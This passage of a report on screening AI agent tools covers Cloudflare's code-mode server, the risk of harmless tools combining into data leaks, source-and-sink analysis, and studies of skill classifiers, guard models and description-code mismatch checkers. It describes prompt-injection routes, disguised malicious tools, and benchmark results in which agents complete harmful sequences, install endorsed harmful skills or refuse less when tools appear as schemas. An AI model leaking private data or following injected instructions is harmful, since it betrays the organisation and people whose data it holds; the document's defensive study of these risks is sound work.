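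Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has taken this approach furthest in a public product. Its API has more than 2,500 operations, including ones for domain names and firewalls. Carey's *Code Mode* explains that the company's MCP server offers all of them through two tools, `search` and `execute`, each with a single string parameter called `code`. The model first writes a program to search the API's documentation, then another to carry out the task. The two definitions take about 1,000 tokens, compared with an estimated 1.17 million for a conventional server. When Cloudflare adds a product, the model can use it without a new definition.

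The office agent's filter would remove `execute` because its name contains "exec", leaving the agent unable to perform any of the 2,500 operations. If the owners made an exception for that name, they would allow all 2,500.

According to Glama's *Cloudflare MCP Server*, a registry page, a user can switch code mode off, and the server then registers every operation as its own tool, with names such as `get_workers_scripts` and `post_d1_database`. A name filter could be useful on that list, since Cloudflare has no reason to disguise its own operations. But the list takes up about 244,000 tokens, which is far less than Carey's estimate for a conventional server but still more than 200 times the size of the two general definitions. Few developers will use that many tokens on every task just to make name filtering possible.

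| Design | What a screener of the first request receives | Where the specific operations appear |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tool search | Every definition | In the same request |
| Anthropic's programmatic calling | Every definition, and a tool for running code | In each call the script makes |
| Tools as code files | A tool for running code | In the files and the model's program |
| Cloudflare's `search` and `execute` | Two general definitions | In the model's program and the requests it makes |

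Both companies run the model's code in a sandbox. Cloudflare's has no file system and blocks direct connections to the internet by default, so a program can reach outside systems only through the functions its host provides. Sandboxing limits what the code can damage on the machine that runs it, but a program with permission to delete a customer's records can still delete them even if the sandbox works perfectly.

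For that reason, Cloudflare's *Build a Code Mode MCP server* says that running code in isolation does not replace authorisation. When people connect to Cloudflare's own server, they choose which permissions to grant, and the agent's access token covers only those. An organisation that builds a similar server for its own systems can also check each request as the program makes it, because the function that sends requests runs outside the sandbox and receives each request's method, address and contents. In most web interfaces, a deletion reaches that function as a DELETE request with the record's address, however the model wrote the program.

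## Composition: tools that are harmless alone and harmful together

A gateway that inspects every request can stop a forbidden deletion, but it checks only one action at a time. Some harm results from several actions that each look ordinary. Composition means using several tools together to produce an effect that none of them produces alone.

Three of the office agent's tools can together leak private data. `search_files` finds a document about staff salaries, `summarise_text` shortens it, and `send_message` sends the summary to someone outside the company. The agent might do this because a dishonest employee asked it to, an outsider hid an instruction in a document, or it misread an honest request. The office filter lets all three tools through, and their names and descriptions are accurate.

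Checking each tool separately can rule out harm by any single tool but not harm by a combination, however accurate the check is. Suppose `search_files` and `send_message` are each acceptable alone but unacceptable together. A filter that approves a set whenever it approves each tool in it must either block a tool that is harmless by itself or approve the pair. This holds whatever evidence the filter uses, so a reviewer who reads every line of each tool's code has the same problem.

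### Counting the combinations

An agent with 20 tools has 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs of tools, 1,140 triples and 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 non-empty subsets. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each would need about 16 hours for the pairs, 95 hours for the triples and almost 50 years of full-time work for all the subsets. Each extra tool roughly doubles the number of subsets.

Order matters too, because an agent can leak a file in a message only if it reads the file first. Three tools can run in six orders, so the 1,140 triples become 6,840 sequences. If the agent can use a tool more than once, there are about 3.4 million sequences of up to five calls.

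A reviewer can check the whole set of tools at once instead of reviewing each combination. Adding a tool doesn't normally take an ability away, so if all 20 tools together can't leak a file, no smaller group of them can. The large number of combinations matters when the full set can do harm and someone has to work out which tools to separate.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, puts this in mathematical form. Let A be the capabilities an agent starts with, and let a list of rules state which capabilities together produce another. Then cl(A), the closure of A, is everything the agent can reach by applying the rules repeatedly. If F is the set of forbidden outcomes, A is safe when cl(A) contains nothing in F. One rule is enough to show how two safe sets can be unsafe together:

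rule: {read private files, send data outside} → leak

cl({read private files}) = {read private files}

cl({send data outside}) = {send data outside}

cl({read private files, send data outside}) = {read private files, send data outside, leak}

Security researchers have known about this kind of failure for decades, as Spera acknowledges. The useful addition is that a program can compute cl(A) in time proportional to the size of the rule list. Writing the rules is the hard part, because the calculation can't find a danger that nobody has described.

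Listing every smallest unsafe set can still take a very long time, because their number can grow exponentially. Spera also claims that testing whether a given set is a smallest unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would make a fast general method very unlikely. This seems to be a mistake, because a program can run the test in polynomial time by computing the closure of the whole set and then the closure with each member left out in turn.

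### Leaking rights in an operating system

Designers of operating systems faced a similar problem with permissions. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents permissions as a table, with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A command checks that certain rights are present, then changes the table by adding or deleting rights, or by creating or destroying subjects and objects. In one example, Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and gives Joe the right to execute Code and read Data.

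Their safety question is whether any sequence of commands can put a particular right into a cell that did not contain it. Each command may be reasonable by itself, so the answer depends on what the commands allow in combination. They proved that no program can answer the question for every permission system:

1. A Turing machine, a simple model of a general computer, has a tape of cells with a symbol in each, and is always in one of a fixed number of states.
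2. A permission table can represent the machine, with one subject for each tape cell and rights that stand for the symbols and the current state.
3. Commands can carry out the machine's moves, creating a new subject whenever the machine needs another cell.
4. One chosen right then appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches its final state.
5. Whether the machine reaches its final state is a version of the halting problem, so no program can determine for every permission system whether a right can leak.

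The answer is different for restricted systems. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, notes that in the same year Jones, Lipton and Snyder described an easy case.

| Permission system | Can a program always determine whether a right can leak? |
|---|---|
| Any commands allowed | No |
| Each command makes only one change | Yes, but probably in exponential time if the commands can vary |
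| No command creates subjects or objects | Yes, but probably in exponential time |
| The system of Jones, Lipton and Snyder | Yes, in time proportional to the system's size |

In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later corrected an error in the analysis of systems whose commands each make one change. Harrison and colleagues did not consider such systems realistic, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes. They also stressed that their general result does not rule out proving a particular system safe.

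The office agent has five fixed tools and fixed permissions. It cannot create subjects, so the undecidability proof does not apply. Spera's calculation is faster still because it assumes an agent never loses a capability, whereas the 1976 commands can delete rights. An agent that installs skills, opens accounts or starts other agents is closer to the general case. An employer can avoid much of this difficulty by fixing the set of tools before a task begins.

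Harrison and colleagues advise leaving trusted subjects out of the analysis, because a file's owner can always give others access to it. An agent's owners should not leave out the model as a trusted subject, because an outsider may be able to influence it.

The larger difference is that an agent can leak data without changing anyone's permissions. The person who receives the salary summary still has no permission to open the salary file, so a table of permissions would look the same before and after the leak.

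### Secure parts that form an insecure whole

Researchers who study information flow ask directly what one user can learn from another's activity. A system has non-interference if users with secret access cannot affect what other users observe. This rules out leaks by any route, including ones that involve no permissions.

McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that connecting two systems that each have this property can produce a system that lacks it. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved McCullough's conjecture that the property survives if there is no feedback, meaning that nothing returns to a system from the ones it feeds. They also gave a way to connect systems with feedback that preserves the property. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, described a different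 property, restrictiveness, which is always preserved when restrictive systems are connected.

We can conclude little about agents from the theorems themselves. They apply to systems with an exact formal description, which nobody has for a large language model. Agents also involve constant feedback, because the model reads each tool's result before choosing the next call. And `search_files` lacks non-interference even on its own, since its job is to let private documents affect what the model writes.

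Certifying that each tool cannot send data outside the company is more useful than certifying that each tool does no harm by itself. Tools that are harmless individually can still do harm together. But if none of the tools can send data out, and the model has no other way to do so, then no combination of the tools can either.

### Labelling sources and sinks

Source-and-sink analysis uses properties of this kind. A source is a tool that reads sensitive data, and a sink is a tool that sends data out or makes a lasting change. The method has three steps:

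1. Label each tool as a source, a sink, both or neither.
2. Draw an arrow wherever one tool's output can reach another tool's input.
3. Flag every path from a source to a sink.

If `run_query` uses a database account that can only read, the office agent's labels are as follows.

| Tool | Source | Sink |
|---|---|---|
| `search_files` | Yes, reads company documents | No |
| `summarise_text` | No | No |
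| `send_message` | No | Yes, sends data out |
| `run_query` | Yes, reads customer records | No |
| `delete_records` | No | Yes, makes a lasting change |

For most agents, the second step takes no work because the model reads every result and writes every argument, so any tool's output can reach any other tool unless the application prevents it. The office agent therefore has 2 × 2 = 4 source-sink pairs to examine, compared with 26 subsets of two or more tools. An agent with 20 tools, of which six are sources and four others are sinks, has 24 such pairs.

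Two of the office agent's four paths end at `send_message` and could leak data. The other two end at `delete_records` and can't leak data, but text in a document might influence which records the agent deletes.

The analysis works only if the tools are labelled correctly. If `summarise_text` runs on a remote server, it is a sink too, because every document it summarises leaves the company. A program that finds sinks by searching tool names for "send" has all the weaknesses of the office filter. The Model Context Protocol's annotations help only a little, because none marks a tool that reads private data.

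### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a version of the method that a user can apply without drawing anything. An agent is in danger if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Access to private data corresponds to a source, and external communication to a sink. Untrusted content matters because models can't reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions in a web page or email, so an outsider's text can get the agent to read private data and send it out.

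Willison argues that MCP makes the combination easy to create by accident, because it encourages people to mix tools from different developers. Each developer can close leaks in their own product but doesn't control what users connect it to. Sinks are also easy to overlook, because any tool that can make a web request, even to load an image, can send data out.

Sometimes one server has all three properties. GitHub's server could read private code and public issues, which anyone can write, and it could publish text in a pull request (a proposed change to a project). Screening could find this combination by checking the server as a whole, but not by checking each tool's name.

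Willison tells users to avoid the combination entirely. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is more flexible. It considers three properties within one session:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent may have any two of these properties without supervision. If it needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to validate its actions. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes such as deletions.

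The office agent has all three if customers' documents are on the company drive. Its owners could remove any one of them.

| Property to remove | Possible change | What the office loses |
|---|---|---|
| A, untrustworthy inputs | Search only documents written by trusted staff | Answers about customers' letters |
| B, private data | Search only published documents and withhold `run_query` | Answers about contracts |
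| C, external effects | Send only to colleagues and withhold `delete_records` | Automatic replies to customers |

An agent can also change configuration during a session. In Meta's example, it first researches on the internet without access to private data, then permanently gives up external communication before it accesses internal systems.

The rule defends against prompt injection, and Meta notes that it does not cover agents' mistakes or people who use agents to do harm. A dishonest employee can give the agent the harmful instruction directly, so the agent needs only B and C to leak the salary file. An agent can also leak the file by picking the wrong recipient, which requires no untrusted input. In both cases, a path from a source to a sink is enough to create a risk.

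### ToolGuardian's written rules

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) turns the same idea into rules that software can enforce. The system gathers facts about each tool, such as whether it reads database records or changes a remote service, then applies the rules to those facts when deciding whether to admit the tool and again when the agent calls it. The rules are in Answer Set Programming, a language in which the programmer states conditions and a solver works out what follows.

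One worked case has a tool that reads a database and another that updates projects on GitHub. The system admits both, and the task permits each call. It still blocks the workflow, under a rule that amounts to this:

```
block the workflow if
    one call reads sensitive data, and
    a later call updates an external project, and
    no exception permits this transfer
```

The rule depends on the order of the calls, not on whether the update contains data from the database. An agent that reads a customer record and then closes an unrelated GitHub task would also need an exception. Avoiding such false alarms would require tracking that data while the agent runs.

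Ravindran and Deochake tested the system on 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and eight with several steps. They compared the written rules with ordinary program code and with a language model that received the same facts and a full policy. All three got every scenario right. However, the researchers designed the scenarios alongside the rules, which weakens this evidence.

Without the composition rules, the ordinary program still got all 12 single-call scenarios right but only four of the eight multi-step ones, because it allowed four workflows it should have blocked. The language model's overall accuracy fell to 75% when it received a shorter policy without explicit rules.

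The accuracy of the system's admission decisions depended heavily on the evidence behind the labels. The researchers tested eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones that kept innocent descriptions. With descriptions alone, the written rules classified eight of the 16 correctly, no better than guessing. Traces of the tools' requests to the operating system raised this to 13, and effects seen in test runs raised it to 14. Adding an analysis of the source code lowered it to 13, because the rules then rejected two powerful but harmless tools.

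### How often safe skills combine badly

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) used a system called SkillReact to measure composition in a real registry. They collected 1,520 skills from ClawHub and used regular expressions to label each with up to eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network. They then listed ten forbidden combinations. For example, reading files and sending data counted as possible data theft.

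Under these labels, 869 skills contained a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 were individually safe, but 47,075 (22.25%) of their 211,575 possible pairs contained a forbidden combination. In one such pair, an expense tracker could read files and a productivity skill could send data.

Many of these alarms were wrong. A regular expression can wrongly flag a phrase such as "no API keys needed" as access to passwords. To check the alarms, the researchers took 200 of them, 20 for each forbidden combination. Two language models assessed each alarm, and a person made the final decision. An alarm counted as valid if both capabilities were real and the harm was plausible. After weighting for how common each combination was, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of alarms were valid (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). The person saw the models' verdicts first, which may have influenced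 the result, and nobody repeated the assessment independently.

This is about 4% of all pairs, if the alarms for a given pair tend to be valid or invalid together. At that rate, 20 individually safe skills chosen at random would form 190 pairs, of which about eight would be risky.

An agent doesn't necessarily cause harm just because it has the means. Wang and colleagues gave six models the same request to download and run a program, and varied only the skills described in the prompt. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 12 with an unrelated pair and 11 with a pair whose combined capabilities matched the request. The risky pair evidently didn't make them more willing to comply. But the models had no working tools, so the test could not measure what the skills would have enabled an agent to do.

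Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, tested that more directly. The first part of their benchmark, SCR-Bench, has 150 cases, each with one skill that finds a target, such as a device or a set of access permissions, and another that acts on it. Trials ran in a simulated environment and counted as harmful only if the second skill changed the target that the first had found. The researchers ran each case five times per condition on nine models.

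| Model | Harmful outcomes, acting skill alone | Harmful outcomes, both skills and a neutral request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.3% | 25.5% |
| GLM-5 | 0.7% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.6% | 48.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.7% | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5% | 91.5% |
| Average | 1.4% | 33.6% |

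The finding skill alone never led to harm, partly because a trial could hardly be scored as harmful unless both skills were used. The scoring is a weaker explanation for the differences between models. Given the same skills and requests, some models almost never completed the harmful sequence, while one nearly always did.

Skills can also combine to cause harm when one affects how the model assesses another. In the second part of the benchmark, a review skill endorsed a harmful skill before the agent decided whether to install it. Across five models, the average installation rate rose from 1.1% without the endorsement to 83.9% with it. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate with the endorsement, at 25.2%. A data-flow diagram would probably miss this risk, because the review skill reads nothing private and sends nothing out.

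The third part tested whether models would treat advice as permission. Ten models approved 15.7% of risky requests after reading unrelated text and 34.0% after another skill gave favourable but non-binding advice. Related text without such advice raised the rate to 27.0%, so composition accounts for only part of the increase.

Xie and colleagues express the risk of a path as

r = a × q,

where a is the probability that the agent follows the path and q is the probability of harm if it does. If N paths each have risk r and are independent, the probability that at least one causes harm is 1 − (1 − r)^N. A risk of 0.1% on each of 190 paths gives 17%, and on each of 1,140 paths it gives 68%. Real paths are not independent, so the formula is only a rough guide to how small risks add up.

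### When nearly every agent gets flagged

Most useful agents read private data and send data out, so source-and-sink analysis may flag nearly all of them. On SkillReact's labels, 70.5% of skills could send data and 45.6% could read files, so a random set of five skills would have about a 95% chance of being able to do both. The labels exaggerate these capabilities, but an office assistant that could do neither would be of little use. Similarly, none of ToolGuardian's three versions admitted a single harmless tool without restrictions, even with its fullest evidence.

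The method is therefore nearly useless for deciding which agents to ban, but it is more useful for deciding where to put a control. The four flagged paths in the office agent pass through only two sinks. Its owners could limit `send_message` to colleagues and have the application check every recipient, which would remove both paths that could carry data outside. Alternatively, they could require a person's approval only when a message is going outside and the agent has already read something private.

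People who see many harmless approval requests may start to approve them without reading. Meta cautions that users may blindly confirm a warning. It also expects its rule to fit some background agents badly because nobody is there to ask.

A check for new combinations avoids repeating old alarms. SkillReact includes one that runs when a user adds a skill. If U is the set of capabilities already installed and N is the set the new skill brings, the check reports

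{ f : f is a forbidden combination, f ⊆ U ∪ N and f ⊄ U }.

The check blocks a skill's installation if the skill would create a critical combination of capabilities, warns the user about less serious combinations, and takes less than a millisecond. But if an agent can already read files and send data, its user gets no further warning about that combination, however many new sources and sinks they add. The check can also list every risky pair that involves the new skill, which would show the user the extra paths.

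Splitting work between two agents can separate a source from a sink, as long as data can't pass between them. If one agent reads salary files and writes notes to a shared folder, and another reads that folder and sends messages, each could pass a separate check even though together they could leak salary data. Spera therefore combines the capabilities of all agents in a group and tests the combined set.

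## Semantic checks: what a definition means and whether the code matches it

Labeling tools as sources and sinks requires working out what each tool does, which word matching does poorly. Two kinds of semantic check do it better. A language model or a trained classifier can read the definition for its meaning, or a program can compare the definition with the tool's code.

Suppose the office agent's developer renames `delete_records` to `record_tool_5` and changes its description to "Permanently clears the listed customer entries". None of the three simple rules tried earlier would match this definition, but anyone who reads it will understand that the tool destroys data. Readers must still trust that the description is accurate, unless they can compare the definition with the code.

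### A classifier that reads skills

Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScreen*, trained a small language model to score agent skills by reading their main instruction file. They treat screening as natural language inference, a standard task in which a model decides whether a text supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. The text is the skill, and the statement is always "This AI agent skill is malicious." The model produces one number for each answer, and the score is

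score = exp(z_s) / (exp(z_s) + exp(z_c) + exp(z_n)),

where z_s, z_c and z_n are the numbers for "supports", "contradicts" and "neither". The score lies between 0 and 1. A registry can flag every skill above some threshold, and lower the threshold to catch more malicious skills at the price of more false alarms.

The researchers trained the model on 6,814 labelled skills and tested it on 1,947 others. No malicious test skill had the same structure as one in the training set. The researchers also ran several other checkers on the same test.

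| Checker | Recall | False-positive rate | False-positive rate at 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillScreen | 95.6% | 3.3% | 22.6% |
| Classifier trained on single words and word pairs | 94.6% | 8.9% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.5, prompted with eight examples | 87.9% | 2.5% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.5, prompted without examples | 72.1% | 0.7% | 91.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted without examples | 65.9% | 2.9% | 92.6% |
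| SkillSpector, static rules | 10.5% | 0.7% | 100% |

The word classifier doesn't analyse meaning, yet it caught almost as many malicious skills as SkillScreen. Much of the improvement over SkillSpector's hand-written rules therefore seems to come from training on thousands of labelled examples. The language model mainly helped by cutting false alarms by more than half. Before this training, it caught only 4.2% of the malicious skills.

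The prompted models did badly at 99% recall partly because each used only 13 to 60 distinct probabilities across the test set, too few for a registry to adjust the threshold finely. Grok 4.3's yes-or-no verdict also contradicted its probability on 242 of the 1,947 skills.

Rewording barely reduced SkillScreen's recall. When Huang and colleagues had another model paraphrase every sentence in 200 malicious skills but leave the commands unchanged, recall fell from 96.6% to 96.0%.

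SkillScreen wrongly flagged harmless skills much more often when they were of an unfamiliar kind. On three collections absent from training, recall was 97.3%, but the false-positive rate rose to 36.0%. One collection had 90 harmless and 90 malicious skills written to the same template, differing only in their commands. The harmless commands read information about the computer, and the malicious ones deleted files. SkillScreen flagged all 180, while GPT-5.5 flagged none of the harmless ones. In this collection, SkillScreen was evidently responding to how the skills looked rather than to what their commands do.

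The main test may also overstate how well SkillScreen detects malicious skills. MalSkillBench, the collection of mostly generated skills described earlier, supplied 967 of the 1,500 malicious test skills. SkillScreen missed 3% of those, but it missed 27% of the 61 skills that came from a study of malicious skills in the wild.

If 1% of a registry's skills were malicious, about 23% of SkillScreen's alarms would be correct at its normal threshold, and 4.5% at the threshold for 99% recall. GPT-5.5, prompted without examples, would be correct in 52% of its alarms but would miss more than a quarter of the malicious skills. Using GPT-5.5 to confirm SkillScreen's alarms doesn't avoid this trade-off, since the combination had a false-positive rate of 0.6% but a recall of 71.8% in the main test. Huang and colleagues recommend the 99% setting only for choosing which skills a person should review.

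Checking what a definition means takes more resources than matching patterns, but not prohibitively more. SkillScreen scored 1,000 skills in about 4.5 minutes on part of one graphics processor. The larger prompted models cost between $4.30 and $8.80 per 1,000 skills.

### Guard models in a running agent

A model can also read definitions as an agent loads them. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a guard that returns "allow" or "block". In one set-up, the guard reads only the user's request. In another, it reads each tool definition when the agent loads it and each tool result before the agent's model receives it. If the guard blocks a definition, the agent continues without that tool. The guard has no tools, so a deceptive definition can cause a wrong verdict but can't make the guard act.

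The researchers tested the guard against eight kinds of attack on agents built with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.3. On average, 80.6% of attacks succeeded without the guard. That fell to 50.6% when the guard read only requests, 53.8% when it read only tool definitions and results, and 41.2% when it read all three.

| Attack | No guard | Guard reads requests | Guard reads definitions and results | Guard reads all three |
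|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server changes its tools after the start | 85% | 40% | 15% | 0% |
| User is tricked into exposing the agent's tool list | 95% | 60% | 35% | 40% |
| Schema does not match the code | 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Description alters the user's inputs | 55% | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Description demands unnecessary calls | 75% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Look-alike tool | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
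| Look-alike server | 90% | 20% | 95% | 20% |
| Network traffic redirected | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Reading definitions made little or no difference to the two attacks that use misleading descriptions, though it might seem best suited to catching them. It didn't help against look-alikes either, probably because a good imitation's definition reads as well as the original's. The guard stopped every attack based on a mismatched schema, but it also did so when it read only the user's request, so this is weak evidence that reading definitions helps.

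Each percentage in the table comes from 20 runs, so a difference of five or ten points could easily be chance. Every scenario was an attack, so the study did not measure how much legitimate work the guard would block. The guard also checks each definition only once, so it does not check any changes a server makes later.

### Models refuse less when tools appear as schemas

The agent's own model also reads every definition, and it might refuse a harmful request even without a guard. But the usual format of tool definitions seems to make refusal less likely. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B the same harmful requests as a chatbot and as an agent. The model refused 58% of them as a chatbot and 3% as an agent.

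To find the cause, they measured how strongly each request activated a pattern inside the model that earlier research had linked to refusal. They calculated the probability that a random harmful request would score higher than a random harmless one, where 50% is chance. For Llama, this was 92.7% in the chatbot setting and 74.0% once the input included tool definitions. The format of the definitions contributed more to this drop than their content. Rewriting the same definitions as plain text brought the figure back to 88.5%, while keeping the schema format but replacing the meaningful words with nonsense raised it only to 77.6%. Two other small open models also recovered with plain text and gained little or nothing from the nonsense words.

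In plain text, the definition of `delete_records` would look like this:

```
delete_records(record_ids)
- Deletes customer records from the database. Use only when the
  user asks for a deletion. Deleted records cannot be restored.
- record_ids: the IDs of the records to delete
```

Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use teaches models to associate schemas with taking action. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) independently supports an effect of this kind. In its experiments, models with tools still held substantial information about whether a request was harmful, but they turned it into refusals differently and less robustly. Much of the change appeared as soon as a tool was visible to the model, before it was told to act.

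Pan and colleagues propose a remedy, SafeKeep, that adds a step before the agent starts work. The same model first reads the request with plain-text tool definitions and assesses whether carrying it out would be unsafe. If the request passes, the agent proceeds with the ordinary schemas. They compared SafeKeep with an otherwise identical step that used schemas, on 176 harmful requests.

| Model | Refused, no extra step | Refused, extra step with schemas | Refused, extra step with plain text |
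|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0% | 6.2% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.3% | 36.9% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.3% | 70.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.6% | 66.4% | 57.4% |
| Average | 23.8% | 45.0% | 70.6% |

Most of the advantage of plain text came from the two smallest models. GPT-5.4 mini refused more harmful requests when given schemas, but its overall accuracy on harmful and harmless requests was lower (61.6%, against 72.2% with plain text). All four models are small or inexpensive, and larger models may behave differently.

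SafeKeep makes agents refuse more harmless requests. The benchmark contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, so the published accuracies imply that the agents handled about 98% of the harmless ones correctly without SafeKeep and about 89% with it. Even so, an organisation that screens definitions with a model can convert them to plain text first at almost no expense and test whether its own model does better.

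### When the description and the code disagree

A model that reads a false definition carefully may still believe it. Shi and colleagues therefore compare what the definition says with what the implementation does. Let Φ stand for a tool's function and Ψ for its side effects, such as changing files or using a lot of computing power. A tool T has a description-code inconsistency when

(Φ_claimed ≠ Φ_actual) or (Ψ_actual ⊈ Ψ_claimed).

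A tool is inconsistent if its code performs less or more than the function its description promises. Side effects count only if the description doesn't disclose them, so warning of a change that the code never makes is not an inconsistency.

They divide the problem into seven subtypes, four for the function and three for side effects. Their running example is a tool with the description "Search local files by name".

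| Subtype | How the example would show it |
|---|---|
| Undeclared function | The code also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | The description promises cloud files too, but the code searches only local ones |
| Misclaimed function | The code deletes the file |
| Ambiguous function | The description says only "Process local files" |
| Undeclared resource use | The code first builds an index of the whole disk |
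| Undeclared lasting change | The code changes who may access the folder |
| Undeclared data leak | The code uploads the search term to an outside server |

Counting ambiguity as an inconsistency partly deals with descriptions too vague to prove false. The checker can flag a description for not saying anything definite about what the tool does, without having to show that it is wrong.

### How DCIChecker works

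DCIChecker, the program that Shi and colleagues built, processes a server written in Python as follows:

1. It finds each tool in the server's code and extracts the name, schema and description.
2. It starts at the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, and collects the project's other functions that this one reaches within three levels of calls. It lists sensitive operations separately, such as network requests, file changes and reads of stored passwords.
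3. It gives a language model the description and the collected code, and asks whether they are consistent.
4. It gives the model the same material again and asks whether they are inconsistent.
5. If both answers give the same verdict and the same subtype, it accepts them. Otherwise it shows the model both explanations and asks for a final decision.

Tracing three levels of calls is usually enough, because the chain of calls within the project ended within two levels for about 85% of the tools analysed.

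Asking opposite questions corrects for a bias in the model's answers. In a test on 400 real tools, asking only about consistency found 47% of the mismatches, because the model tended to accept any description that was not plainly wrong. Asking only about inconsistency found all of them, but 21% of the alarms were false. The full procedure found 97%, with 4% of its alarms false. The two answers differed for 153 of the 400 tools, so the final decision was often necessary.

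### How common mismatches are

Shi and colleagues ran DCIChecker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 public servers. It flagged a mismatch in 1,907 tools (9.93%), and 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool. Another 2,170 tools had no description, so the program could check only 17,030, of which it flagged 11.2%.

About three-quarters of the mismatches concerned the tool's function. Overclaiming was the most common subtype, at 35% of the total. Undeclared side effects made up a quarter, or about 470 tools (2.5% of the collection).

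Some of the cases could cause real damage to an employer who relied on the tools' descriptions. One tool was described as a way to "execute SQL queries safely" on a salary database, but its code ran any SQL it received and saved the changes. Another was described as converting PDF files on the user's own machine, but it uploaded them to an outside service. A third was described as asking for the user's approval before placing an order on a financial exchange, but its code placed the order immediately.

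The 8% of servers with at least three mismatches accounted for 60% of all mismatches, so a registry could make considerable progress by contacting fewer than 200 developers.

### Testing DCIChecker against other scanners

To measure DCIChecker's accuracy, the researchers checked by hand 200 tools it had flagged and 200 it had passed. They found eight false alarms and five missed mismatches, so 197 of the 400 tools had real mismatches. They also built 280 mismatched tools, 40 of each subtype, and ran other scanners on both sets.

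| Scanner | What it is for | Real mismatches found, of 197 | Constructed mismatches found, of 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCIChecker | Mismatches | 192 | 263 |
| MCPDiff, rebuilt from its published description | Mismatches | 90 | 112 |
| Agent Scan | Security risks in agents and their tools | 50 | 69 |
| Bandit | Insecure Python code | 34 | 58 |
| MCP-Shield | Security risks in MCP servers | 21 | 8 |
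| Semgrep | Insecure code in many languages | 5 | 12 |

The comparison on real tools favours DCIChecker because its output determined which tools were tested. Of the 197 mismatches, 192 were included because DCIChecker had already flagged them. DCIChecker also did far better than the others on the constructed set, which avoids this problem, but its designers built that set around their own seven subtypes. Most of the other scanners look for security problems and were not meant to find mismatches. DCIChecker was weakest on ambiguity, finding 26 of the 40 constructed cases.

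The sampling also inflates the 97% recall. The sample contains 200 tools that DCIChecker flagged and 200 that it passed, but in the full collection it passed about eight times as many as it flagged, so the sample gives its misses too little weight. If the error rates in the sample hold for all 17,030 tools, DCIChecker found about 1,830 real mismatches and missed about 380. Its recall would then be about 83%, and about 13% of the tools would have a mismatch. This is a loose estimate because it depends on only five misses in the sample.

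### Similar checks for servers and skills

Cisco's MCP scanner makes a similar comparison in its "behavioral code scanning", which reads the code without running it. The scanner treats every input to a tool as untrusted and traces it across functions and files until it reaches a sensitive operation, such as a network request. A language model then compares these traces with the tool's documentation.

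Cisco argues that each method makes up for a weakness of the other. Tracing data is precise, but it doesn't show whether a network request is part of the tool's job. A language model can assess that, but it may miss a path through the code or report one that doesn't exist. Cisco's example is a real email tool that secretly copied every message to an outsider. Sending email requires a network connection, so a rule against network requests would also flag legitimate email tools. Only the undisclosed recipient makes this tool suspicious. Cisco says its scanner would have caught the tool, but its announcement of the feature gives no detection rates.

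*SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied the comparison to agent skills, which mix instructions and code. Its program extracts what a skill declares and what it implements, links related statements on each side, and searches for counterparts in both directions. This lets it match one short declaration to several steps of code. It also runs some code under controlled conditions, so it is not purely a semantic check.

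They tested it on the 500 most downloaded skills on ClawHub and 133 skills from a collection of attacks. Human reviewers found 319 of the 633 skills inconsistent. The program caught 89% of these, and 87% of its alarms were right, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 14% of the consistent skills. It was worse at locating the exact mismatch, with a recall of 58%, so a reviewer would often have to search the skill for the problem.

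### Most mismatches are not attacks

Even if all 133 skills from the attack collection were inconsistent, at least 186 of the 500 popular ones were too. It is very unlikely that more than a third of the most popular skills are malicious. Shi and colleagues point to ordinary causes, such as developers adding a feature and forgetting to update the description, or describing a feature they have not finished.

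Blocking every mismatched tool would therefore remove mostly harmless ones. In a registry of 10,000 tools with 100 harmful ones, about 1,000 would have a mismatch at the rate DCIChecker found. Even if all 100 harmful tools were among them, only one mismatched tool in ten would be harmful. A better response is to ask the developer to correct the description, and to block tools only for undisclosed data transfers and similar cases.

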